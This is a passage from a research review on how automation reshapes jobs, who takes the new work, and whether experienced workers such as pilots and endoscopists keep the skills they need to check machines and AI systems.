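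After four weeks the radiologists tried staying away to make the technologists more independent, but the technologists came to the office with questions, and within about two weeks the radiologists were back. The situation improved only when the hospital moved out the four technologists the radiologists considered least able and brought in radiologists who were new to CT. These newcomers were more willing to ask for help than the radiologists at Suburban, and they and the technologists began to advise each other. Even so, radiologists at Urban made more of the decisions than those at Suburban throughout the 37 weeks that Barley observed.

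Barley argued that the scanner had upset existing roles, and that what people did next depended on how much each group knew compared with the other. Black and colleagues built a computer simulation of this process in which people get better at running the scanner as they use it, so others leave more of the decisions to them, and they gain still more experience. In the simulation, the hospital benefits soonest when doctors and technologists have similar expertise in operating the machine. The simulation makes Barley's explanation more precise, but it is not an independent test because it was built to reproduce what happened at the two hospitals he studied.

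Hunter (2010), in *Same technology, different outcome?*, re-examined Barley's study and questioned its usual interpretation. One reason for caution is that the hospitals staffed their units differently from the start. If Suburban had opened with Urban's technologists, it might have developed as Urban did. Barley also counted who made decisions but did not measure whether the decisions were right. Because the scanners displaced hardly anyone, we can learn from the study how a new machine can redistribute specification work among people who keep their jobs, but we cannot calculate a move-up rate from it.

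### Why some experts kept the planning

In factories, the machine's design affected how much control workers kept. Noble cites a 1968 British study by Erik Christiansen, who found that machinists kept both their old pay scale and control of the whole job only where the equipment used record-playback or a plugboard that they could set up themselves. Christiansen found only six record-playback machines, so the sample is small. A suitable machine did not guarantee this control. CNC later made it technically possible for operators at Lynn to program their machines, but their managers locked the controls.

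Operators also needed a way to learn programming, and companies could unintentionally take it away. Adler describes organizations that promoted shop-floor workers to manufacturing engineer until new systems required people who could program. At one maker of printed circuit boards, the proportion of these engineers with degrees rose from 40 percent in 1980 to 68 percent in 1986. At another, it rose from under 15 percent to 100 percent in ten years. Manufacturing specialists still planned the work, but fewer of them had ever done it themselves.

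Martin and Beach (1992), in *Technical and Symbolic Knowledge in CNC Machining*, gave machining problems to workers with different backgrounds and found that machinists and engineers thought about them differently. Learning to program also seemed to change how people thought. The participants, who worked with CNC machines, were convinced that hands-on experience mattered and did not want a future workforce to go without it. The same worry has since come up about surgical trainees and robots. Experienced people may overrate their own training, but the difference in thinking suggests that a programmer and a machinist who check the same program might notice different mistakes.

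Good results did not always persuade managers to share control. Noble describes an American experiment in which machine operators worked without a foreman, scheduled their own parts and had some training in programming. Morale improved, and absenteeism and scrap fell. The company ended the experiment after a few years, saying that the bonus it paid participants would cost too much if extended to other plants. A union official who had supported the scheme thought managers were afraid of losing control of the workforce.

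At NUMMI, a California car plant that General Motors and Toyota ran together, Adler found that workers had to follow written procedures to the tenth of a second, but they wrote and revised the procedures themselves, and the plant had no engineers for the purpose. Workers can therefore have very little freedom in carrying out a plan and still have had a large part in making it, so strict rules do not necessarily mean the separation of planning from doing that worried Braverman.

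Faster machines can make it more expensive to leave out people who can recognize a fault. The manager of a circuit-board plant told Adler that "the consequences of not thinking have gone way up" as machines went from inserting 5,000 components an hour to 12,000, and in some cases 120,000. If a machine inserts the wrong part for a minute before anyone notices, that is about 83 bad components at the old speed and 2,000 at the highest one. An employer then has good reason to want such a person at the machine. But the employer may not trace the expense to having excluded that person. At Lynn, a machine that stood idle overnight because the operator could not edit its program would probably have been recorded as downtime.

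## Census and payroll data on displaced workers and new kinds of work

Researchers who study a single workplace lose track of people who leave it. Noble could watch the operators who stayed at Lynn and Kongsberg, but had no way to follow the machinists who had left. Weinberg's office records included the 328 clerks who quit, but contain nothing about them after they resigned. A census is meant to count everybody, wherever they now live. Researchers who can find the same person in two censuses can see whether someone who lost a job to a machine is still working ten years later, and at what. They can also compare that person with similar people who didn't lose their jobs to machines, which gives some idea of what would have happened without the machine. However, a census records only a few words about a person's job once a decade, and nothing about how well they do it.

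### Telephone operators and the dial

In 1920 about 2 percent of American working women were telephone operators, who connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Over the next two decades AT&T, which ran most of the network, installed mechanical switches that let callers dial for themselves. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used the fact that cities switched to dial at different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, and Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, switched in March 1939, so only the operators in Lawrence went through the change between the 1920 and 1930 censuses.

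A "cutover" from switchboard to dial took only a few minutes, and local newspapers announced it so people would know when to start dialing. Feigenbaum and Gross searched more than 26,000 newspaper pages for cutover dates. They concentrated on cities of up to 100,000 people, where the whole town usually changed at once. Of about 2,850 such cities, 261 had their first cutover by 1940. Bigger cities tended to switch earlier, so the comparison allows for trends that differ by city size.

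Women were hard to trace from one census to the next because most changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used FamilySearch, a genealogy site where people attach census entries to their ancestors. This let them follow 27,473 operators, about 17 percent of those they looked for, over ten years. Women without descendants are presumably less likely to have a page on the site. Feigenbaum and Gross reweighted the sample to correct for the differences they could measure, but it may still be unrepresentative in ways they could not measure.

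They compared each operator with working women of about her age and family situation in the same neighborhood. Ten years later, operators in cities without a cutover were about 25 percentage points more likely than these neighbors to be telephone operators, compared with 16 points in cities with one. The cutover to dial therefore reduced operators' chance of still being in the job by about a third.

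Operators aged 26 or over did worst. A cutover lowered their chance of still being telephone operators by 12 to 14 percentage points and their chance of working at all by about 7. The effect on younger operators' employment was smaller and less certain, partly because many of them would have stopped working anyway. Operators of all ages who kept working were about 10 points more likely to move into a lower-paying group of occupations. Typical pay in their new occupations was 5 or 6 percent lower than it would otherwise have been.

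Very few operators moved up into work on the new system. A cutover raised an operator's chance of having a different job in the telephone industry, including clerical jobs, by about one percentage point. The companies needed technicians to maintain the switches, but nearly all technicians were men. Much of the instructing was no longer paid work, because callers now told the machine where to connect them.

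A 1933 report by the Women's Bureau of the US Department of Labor, which Feigenbaum and Gross summarize, describes what happened to 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later, the telephone company had taken back 18 of them, some at exchanges in other cities. Another 33 had found work elsewhere, including 10 in shops, 8 in clerical jobs and 7 on private switchboards. The remaining 27 apparently had no job. Many of those with jobs had been unemployed for a time and were earning less than before.

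### Women who would have become operators

The number of young operators in a city fell by 50 to 80 percent after a cutover. This closed off work for many more people than worked at the switchboards at any one time, because turnover was as high as 40 percent a year. An exchange with 100 operators might have hired 40 new ones each year. As many as 10 to 15 percent of the women in some age groups may have lost the chance of a first job as an operator.

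Yet young women who reached working age after the change were about as likely to have a job as before. They went into other occupations instead:

| Occupation | Change in share of working women aged 16–20 | Change in share of working women aged 21–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone operator | −1.9 points | −1.2 points |
| Typist, stenographer or secretary | +0.5 points | +0.6 points |
| Restaurant worker | +1.2 points | +0.4 points |

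Workers in their early twenties often found office jobs that paid about as well as switchboard work, while teenagers more often waited tables for lower pay.

Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that a cutover changed young women's employment rate by only 0.03 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way. This is good evidence against a large rise in unemployment. But the lost operator jobs amounted to 0.66 points, which is within that margin, so the estimate can't quite rule out that nothing replaced them. The study's wage data are weaker still and can't rule out a change of 10 percent in either direction.

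The newcomers did better than the operators partly because they had not yet spent years on a skill that only one large local employer wanted. A girl who left school after the cutover could learn to type, while an operator of 30 had to start again. Growing demand for secretaries also helped, with most of the new jobs in industries that had not employed them before. In manufacturing cities, and during the Depression, fewer new jobs appeared to replace those lost.

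### New York typesetters

Fifty years later, the US General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, looked for evidence on what happened to people displaced by automation and found almost none. GAO's *Advances In Automation Prompt Concern Over Increased U.S. Unemployment* (1982) describes one small exception, a pair of studies of typesetters in New York City. The machines that replaced them let an operator at a keyboard choose the type size and column width, then check the text on a screen before printing. This was still typesetting in a sense, and a typesetter would have known what to look for when checking the screen.

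About 1,000 typesetters lost their jobs in the late 1970s. More than 600 had to look for work in other fields, and the rest retired. A follow-up study contacted 44 who were unemployed. Many of the typesetters either took menial jobs or never went back to work. Manufacturers offered courses on the new equipment, often free, but apparently only for people the employer intended to keep.

Public retraining was inadequate for displaced typesetters. They could earn $20,000 a year or more, which disqualified them from much of the main federal program, and most of its courses were for low-paid entry-level jobs. Less than 1 percent of the relevant budget went to retraining people displaced by technology. The allowance paid during classes was too small to support a family.

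The follow-up can't be used to calculate a move-up rate. It covered only people who were out of work, so neither the 44 nor the 1,000 included typesetters who stayed and learned the new machines. But it does show that employers decided whom to keep before anyone received training, an obstacle that the census could not have shown for the telephone operators.

### Counting jobs that did not exist before

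Economists use "new work" for kinds of job that people have only recently begun to report. Secretaries in the 1930s don't qualify, because the occupation was old even though it was new to some industries. The census asks people to describe their work in their own words. To sort the answers, the Census Bureau keeps an index of about 35,000 job titles, and roughly every ten years it adds titles that have become common. "Artificial intelligence specialist" entered the index in 2000 and "cybersecurity analyst" in 2018.

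Researchers used to estimate employment in new work by counting titles. If an occupation had 200 titles and 10 were new, they assumed that 5 percent of its workers did new work. In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) instead matched each person's description of their job to the most similar title in the index. They found that 18 percent of American workers in 2011–2023 had jobs whose titles had appeared since 1970, compared with the roughly one in three that counting titles would have given.

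The index misses work that changes under an old title. It would probably have missed the programming that the ENIAC women did, since the army called them operators. It also misses the change when a bookkeeper starts spending the day checking software's entries but keeps the same title. The index is also slow to add new work. Its latest edition dates from 2018, so it contains nothing that arose from chatbots, and the Bureau added few titles in 1990 and 2010, probably for administrative reasons.

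Many of the new titles, such as "conference planner" and "drama therapist," have little to do with machines. Autor and colleagues used a language model to identify the titles linked to technology, and people who checked a sample of its labels agreed with 95 percent of them. Jobs with those titles made up about a third of employment in new work. But many people in these jobs, such as wind turbine erectors, neither program a machine nor check its output.

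Autor and colleagues conclude that younger and better-educated people do a disproportionate share of new work. Their figures support the part about education much more strongly than the part about age:

| Group | Compared with | Difference in chance of doing new work | Difference within the same occupation, industry and county |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced degree | High school | +4.9 points | +2.9 points |
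| Bachelor's degree | High school | +5.2 points | +1.6 points |
| Aged 30–54 | Under 30 | +1.3 points | −0.4 points |
| Aged 55–64 | Under 30 | +0.3 points | −0.8 points |

Across the whole economy, people over 30 are slightly more likely than younger people to do new work, because more of them are in the occupations where it appears. Among people in the same line of work, the young are more likely to do it, but by less than one percentage point. The age differences were also small in 1950.

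People with experience in older jobs could also move into new work. Autor and colleagues linked records for 1.8 million people who had jobs in both 1940 and 1950. Of those in old kinds of work in 1940, 7.2 percent were in new work ten years later, close to the 7.5 percent for the whole group. The share was much higher, at 19 percent, among people already in new work in 1940.

Local demand helped existing residents move into new kinds of work, so the new jobs did not all go to outsiders. In counties where the government had financed large wartime factories, people who had already lived and worked there in 1940 were 0.4 percentage points more likely to be in new work by 1950, against an average of 5.7 percent.

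None of these figures separates displaced workers from other workers. Someone who left an old job in 1945 for a better one counts the same as someone whose job a machine took. The linked sample also includes only people who had a job in both years, so it leaves out people like the older telephone operators who stopped working.

### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

Payroll records arrive monthly, so researchers can use them to study a technology that is still spreading. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do.

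They found no sign of widespread job losses. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, employment in the sample grew by 6 percent overall and by 4 percent in the most exposed occupations. Among people aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young people in exposed jobs at the start, there were now 89, rather than the 110 there would have been if those jobs had grown as fast as the others. This 19 percent shortfall was up from 15 percent a year earlier. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

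Young people left the most exposed occupations less often than before, and their exit rate fell at least as much there as in the least exposed ones. The gap came from reduced hiring, so most of those affected never had the job. They are more like the young women who would have become operators, or the clerks Weinberg's offices did not need to hire, than like the typesetters.

Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet suggested that the drop might be due to interest rates, which rose sharply in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Adjusting the payroll data for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates made almost no difference. Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent effect of AI. Adjusting the payroll data for remote work reduced the gap between the occupations most and least exposed to AI from 18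 points to 15.

Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation cut the gap to 9 points, and with all the controls together it was 8 points and no longer statistically significant. The payroll data can't distinguish between two possible reasons for this. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have been hurting young graduates. Or AI may be best at what people learn from formal education, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect it is supposed to isolate.

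The timing raises another doubt, because Frank and colleagues found that exposed jobs were already deteriorating before ChatGPT. Some decline was to be expected after these occupations boomed during the pandemic. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the boom had already reversed by November 2022 and that the gap kept widening for more than three years afterward, which counts against a simple return to normal.

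The biggest problem is that the gap between the most and least exposed occupations is much smaller in a national survey. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 13 points in the ADP sample but 2 points in the American Community Survey, where it could easily have been zero. ADP's clients tend to be larger firms, and the main sample includes only firms that stayed in it throughout, so the payroll data would largely miss any young people who were finding similar work at small new companies. Hiring of young people for exposed jobs appears to have slowed at the firms in the sample, but how much it slowed nationally, and how much of the slowdown AI caused, remain uncertain.

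### New tasks in existing jobs

A payroll record gives someone's occupation but not whether they spend the morning writing code or reviewing what an AI system wrote. Researchers can use surveys to find out. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2023 and 2024. The workers were in 11 occupations exposed to chatbots, and their answers were linked to official employment records. Most employers were encouraging chatbot use, which was creating new tasks.

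*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), a later version of the study, rules out average effects of more than 2 percent on earnings or recorded hours two years after ChatGPT's launch. The work itself had changed more, as employers had reorganized tasks and added new ones, including generating content with AI, overseeing the AI and fitting it into the workplace's systems. Humlum and Vestergaard also found that people who adopted chatbots were moving into better-paid occupations where the tools were more useful, but too few had moved to raise average earnings.

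This is specification and supervisory work, and much of it went to people who already had the job. If a chatbot had taken over some of their old tasks, they also count as displaced workers in the broad sense, like the programmers who stopped writing machine code when compilers arrived. By that definition, displaced workers' share of the new work could be high, but it is a share of tasks rather than jobs. A survey of people in an occupation also misses people who have left it or never got in. The results also cover chatbot use only up to about the end of 2024, when AI could do much less without supervision than it can now.

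### Newcomers, displaced workers and senior staff

These records only partly support the idea that newcomers take the new jobs. Displaced workers rarely got them, as the telephone operators and typesetters show, but the people who did were often not newcomers either. Age made little difference to who did new work, and people in older kinds of work moved into it at close to the average rate. In Weinberg's offices, displaced staff got only 52 of the 915 computer jobs, but other employees got most of the rest. The people most likely to get the new jobs seem to have been well-educated workers whose existing jobs had not been automated.

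AI may be moving the advantage further toward experienced workers. In the ADP sample, employment in the two most exposed groups of occupations grew by about 10 percent among people aged 35 to 49 but fell among the youngest workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of how people use Anthropic's chatbot Claude to separate occupations where users mostly delegate tasks to the AI from those where they mostly work with it. Delegation was associated with lower employment among young workers, a link that weakened with age, while collaboration was associated with slightly higher employment among people over 40. One possible reason is that AI can replace knowledge people get from books more easily than knowledge they get from practice.

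Telephone automation also favored experienced workers. After switching to dial service, the telephone companies still needed operators for long-distance, information and emergency calls. These were harder to handle than local calls, so the companies wanted better-trained operators, who tended to be older. The dial displaced existing operators and also closed the occupation to new ones. The payroll data on AI so far show mainly the second effect.

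Growth among experienced workers is also weak evidence that anyone moved up. Suppose an accounting firm asks its experienced accountants to check an AI system's work and stops replacing beginners who leave. Payroll records would show steady employment among the experienced accountants, and a survey would find that existing staff did all the new supervisory work. Neither would include the people the firm would otherwise have hired, some of whom would have learned to do the checking.

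## Studies of whether experienced workers keep skills they no longer use

A firm that has its senior accountants check an AI system's work relies on what they learned when they did the accounts themselves. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why this arrangement might work less well over time. The paper is about process-plant control rooms, with some examples from aircraft, but its reasoning applies wherever people watch a machine do work they used to do.

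### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge starts with a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and tries to eliminate them from the system. The designer automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operators with the rest, which in practice means watching the machine and taking over when something goes wrong.

Taking over from an automated system requires skill with the controls. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting with very few adjustments, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots and overcorrects. Skills fade without use, and Bainbridge thought the judgment of how much to adjust and when was especially vulnerable. An expert who has spent a long time watching the machine may perform like a beginner. If the readings then start to swing, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was clumsy. Operators usually take over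 because something is already wrong, and handling that takes more skill than ordinary running did.

Taking over a plant manually also requires knowledge. People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and Bainbridge argued that operators learn how a plant behaves only by acting on it and seeing the result. They also need to know what the plant is doing when they take over. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone answering an alarm doesn't have time for that, so even an expert in perfect practice would start at a disadvantage.

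Watching the machine is no easier, because laboratory studies had shown that even highly motivated people lose attention after about half an hour of looking at a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can do the watching, but somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. And if the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, it is unclear how the operator is supposed to know when a decision is wrong, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

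She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would lack those skills.

Bainbridge based most of her argument on what psychologists knew about memory and attention, and she had few measurements of operators before and after automation. How serious the problem is depends on how quickly people lose a skill they have stopped using and how much practice they get from watching a machine do the work.

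### How quickly unused skills fade

For many years, the main summary of research on skill loss was a 1998 meta-analysis, or statistical pooling of many studies, by Arthur and colleagues. According to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026), they found that people lose skills they don't use, and lose them faster on mental tasks and tasks that depend on accuracy than on physical ones. The loss also grew with time, but most studies in the early reviews had retested people after only days or weeks.

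Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, a doctoral dissertation, added newer studies with gaps of months or years, many of them from medicine. The journal version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), combines 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills that involve some physical action:

| Measure of performance | Further loss per month without use | Time to lose half the gain from training |
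|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.08 standard deviations | About 6.5 months |
| Accuracy and speed combined | 0.06 standard deviations | About 11 months |
| Speed | 0.06 standard deviations | About 13 months |

A standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another. At a loss of 0.08 standard deviations a month, a person's accuracy falls by nearly one standard deviation after a year without practice. Someone who had been average in the group would then perform worse than about five-sixths of it.

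These rates are averages over very different tasks, so they don't show how quickly skills fade in any particular job. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a smaller meta-analysis of 111 results, also found substantial losses after more than a day without use, but no clear linear relationship between the size of the loss and the length of the gap. The larger study found signs that the rate depends on the type and complexity of the task and on whether people occasionally get to perform it.

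It is less clear how far the figures apply to experts, because the table measures losses against what people gained in training, and many of those people had only just learned the skill. In one study that Tatel describes, only 5 percent of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after first qualifying. A doctor who had been resuscitating people for 20 years would probably forget more slowly. Experts who work alongside a machine also rarely stop practising completely. Accountants who check an AI system still spend their days thinking about accounts, which may preserve some of their skills better than others.

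### Pilots who fly with computers

Airline pilots are a good group for studying which skills last without use, because they keep flying while computers do more of the work. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer reported a study in which they trained people to fly on instruments, kept them from flying for four months and then tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well if they had learned to do so thoroughly. But they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures, picturing where the aircraft was, calculating in their heads and recognizing that something was abnormal.

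In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues asked whether automation has the same effect on pilots who never stop flying. They recruited 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, and put each in a NASA simulator for about five hours. A copilot carried out routine instructions but was told not to point out problems or suggest solutions.

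The pilots handled the aircraft fairly well by hand, although only two said they ever practiced with all the automatic aids switched off. As they approached the airport, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude on 5 of 48 occasions when flying by hand with no guidance, compared with 1 of 48 on autopilot. With so few errors, the difference could easily be due to chance. They had most trouble when only part of the automation was on. After breaking off a landing, they missed the assigned speed on 12 of 32 occasions when the computer controlled the engines and displayed steering guidance, but on only 2 of 32 when they did everything themselves. A similar pattern appeared earlier in the flight, which Casner and colleagues suspected was because pilots did not fully understand how the automatic throttle behaves without the autopilot.

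The pilots had more frequent and more serious problems with the mental side of flying. All 16 had learned to navigate by radio beacons, but none had practiced it recently, because a computer now follows the route for them. Without that computer, 15 of the 16 could still tune in a beacon and fly to it. But the pilots missed an assigned altitude on 5 of 32 occasions, by an average of 4,686 feet. Errors that large seem more likely to come from forgetting an instruction than from flying unsteadily.

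Casner and colleagues also secretly switched off the warning system and made some instruments fail. In two of the tests, they introduced an error into the pilot's own compass display or altimeter but left the others in the cockpit working, so the pilot could catch the fault by comparing them. In the third, they made every airspeed reading wrong in a consistent way, so comparing the readings could not reveal the fault, and the pilot had to know roughly what the speed should be. Recognizing failures was one of the things the pilots had trouble with, and it is the part of the experiment most like checking a machine.

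About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20 percent of the time on autopilot and 7 percent of the time when flying by hand with no guidance. How well a pilot did on the mental tasks was related to how much that pilot's mind wandered while the automation was on. Casner and colleagues took this to mean that pilots may keep these skills if they closely follow what the computer is doing. Alternatively, pilots who were weaker at navigation may have found the computer harder to follow, and their minds wandered as a result.

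The experiment shows which skills were weak in 2014 but not how much each had declined. Nobody had tested the 16 pilots before they began to fly with computers, and there was no comparison group of pilots who flew without them. Navigation and diagnosis may also have been the harder tasks to begin with.

Haslbeck and Hoermann's 2016 study, with a sample nearly eight times as large, suggests that hand-flying skills are less secure. In it, 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a precision approach by hand. Gan and Gan report that recent practice predicted the pilots' performance better than either total flying experience or time since flight school. Recent practice may not be the whole cause, since pilots who are good at flying by hand may choose to do more of it.

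The two results conflict less than they first appear to. Casner and colleagues recorded an error only when a pilot strayed by more than 10 knots or 300 feet, so a pilot's flying could become noticeably less smooth without counting as an error. With only 16 pilots, they were also unlikely to detect a modest effect of practice. Pilots may keep enough hand-flying skill to fly safely while losing some of the fine control that Bainbridge expected to decline.

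### Colonoscopy in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the lining of the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, mainly to find and remove adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Hospitals judge doctors partly by their adenoma detection rate, the percentage of examinations in which they find at least one. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centers that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). The AI was then switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those in the three months after. They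 excluded the first 100 examinations at each center after the change, to give doctors time to get used to the system.

| Examinations | Number | With at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Yet when they worked without AI, they now found adenomas in six fewer patients per hundred than before, with a margin of error from about 2 to 10. The rate fell in all four centers, and the drop was about as large after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, searched for direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI and found only this study.

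### Objections to the Polish study

The later group included more men and more people under sedation than the earlier group, and Budzyń and colleagues say both differences would normally raise the detection rate. But the later group's median age was three years lower, and adenomas are much more common after 60. The adjustment accounted for these known differences but not for unrecorded ones, and nobody had recorded why more than a third of the patients needed a colonoscopy. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thought some bias from differences between the patients was likely to remain.

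The clinics also became much busier after Poland suspended its national screening program on January 1, 2022. They took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), suggested that doctors may have been tired or short of time. A doctor who hurries will miss growths even without having lost any skill. Withdrawal time, the minutes a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the scope, would have helped to test this explanation, but Budzyń and colleagues had no record of it.

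The results with the AI on add to the doubt. An earlier randomized trial found that the same device raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken these doctors from 28.4 to about 34 percent, but they reached only 25.3 percent. Their skills may have declined so much that the AI could not make up for it. But a heavier workload or a change in the patients would also have lowered detection, both with and without the AI.

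Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that other measures did not clearly fall, which they find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weaker than it sounds. The average number of adenomas found per examination dropped from 0.54 to 0.43, a fall of a fifth that narrowly missed statistical significance. The rate for advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, held steady at about 0.06 per examination, but the doctors found only about 50 in the first period and 40 in the second, too few to rule out a fairly large change. They found six cancers in the first period and eight in the second.

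The drop also varied widely among the doctors. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent. At the center with the highest initial rate, nearly 40 percent, the rate fell by 12 percentage points. An unusually good three-month period tends to be followed by a more ordinary one even if nothing else changes. This could explain why the best performers fell furthest, but not why the rate dropped in every center.

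### Forgetting or inattention

Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors had probably not forgotten how to find adenomas. They were still practicing, with 648 examinations done without AI in the second period, only 18 percent fewer than before. Osmani doubted that people with such long experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

Experiments suggest how using AI could weaken doctors' own ability to detect disease. Budzyń and colleagues cite a study by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes moved less across the image when AI was also searching for polyps, and a mammography experiment in which people detected less when they expected AI support. In a reply to the Polish study, the gastroenterologists Levartovsky and Kopylov described the danger as "looking for AI markings and not for polyps". A doctor who gets used to waiting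 for the markings could keep doing so when the AI is off.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, offered a more favorable interpretation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practice that part less and can turn their attention to something else, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. They call this "skill reallocation", and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. The Polish study can't show whether it happened, because nobody measured the tasks to which the doctors might have turned.

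The cause matters for oversight because a doctor who has only stopped searching might recover as soon as someone points it out or permanently removes the AI, while a doctor who can no longer recognize a flat, pale growth would need retraining. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two colleagues called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for better trials.

### Results from Norway and Japan

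A larger study by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (June 2026), followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors, who had each done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more in 28.3 percent of examinations before using AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent after they stopped using it.

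The experienced doctors in Norway may have lost no skill at all. Their odds of finding a polyp were 7 percent lower, but the margin of error runs from 24 percent lower to 12 percent higher. Three of the six doctors got better and three got worse. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma without AI were 31 percent lower after the system arrived. Given the Norwegian margin of error, a lasting loss that large looks unlikely, at least for polyps of this size.

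Pedersen and colleagues think the two studies could both be right. The Polish doctors were switching between AI and no AI from day to day, while the Norwegians were tested after the AI was removed. If the problem is a habit of waiting for the AI's marker, it might disappear once the marker is gone. Another possible reason is that AI didn't help the experienced Norwegian doctors even while they had it, so they had little reason to start depending on it.

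Okumura and colleagues (2025) ran a longer test at a Japanese hospital, reported in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*. They installed AI in half of the examination rooms and followed the results for three years. The study covered 53 doctors and 4,712 examinations, according to an *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving, and the others showed no significant change. But doctors may improve over three years through ordinary experience, as Pedersen and colleagues point out, and this could hide a loss caused by AI.

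There is also a dispute about what the Japanese doctors were detecting. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the journal, noted that they had found significantly more large adenomas in the rooms without AI, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancers. The letter suggests that the AI may distract doctors with tiny growths that hardly matter. The study matched patients on known characteristics but did not randomize them, so the patients in the rooms without AI may have had more cancers to find. Still, the adenoma detection rate counts a patient with one tiny growth the same as a patient with a large, dangerous one, so a doctor's rate could hold steady while the doctor became worse at finding the growths that matter most.

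### Doing the work and judging the result

Most of these researchers tested whether people could still do a task themselves, but oversight often requires judging whether a machine has done it correctly. Tatel's meta-analysis, the largest collection of evidence on fading skills, deliberately excludes tests in which people only have to recognize a correct action, on the grounds that someone may be able to recognize one without being able to perform it. It therefore provides very little evidence about how long people can keep judging other people's work, or a machine's.

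For some tasks, checking an answer is much easier than producing it. Most people who once learned to work out square roots by hand have forgotten how, but if a calculator gives 43 as the square root of 1,849, they can confirm this by multiplying 43 by 43. Katherine Johnson, by contrast, checked the computer's figures for John Glenn by calculating them again. If redoing the work is the only way to check an answer, people who can no longer do the work can't check it.

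Colonoscopy includes both kinds of checking, because the AI can mark a harmless fold as a growth or fail to mark a real one. To reject a false mark, the doctor only has to judge the spot the AI has marked, but to catch a missed growth, the doctor has to search the whole lining as if the AI were not there. The detection rate without AI measures this second ability. If the Polish result is real, doctors had become worse at catching what the AI misses. They may have been as good as ever at rejecting its false alarms, and perhaps better, since they now saw so many of them. None of the three colonoscopy studies tested how well doctors reject false alarms.

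The pilots' skills divide in a similar way. A pilot needs hand-flying skills to take over from the autopilot, but not to notice that two altimeters show different altitudes. Both tasks require keeping track of where the aircraft is and what should happen next. Those abilities deteriorated within four months in Mengelkoch's pilots, and Casner's pilots had trouble with them too. So the skills that seem to fade soonest are the ones an overseer needs most, while the better-preserved hand skills matter mainly after someone has noticed the problem.

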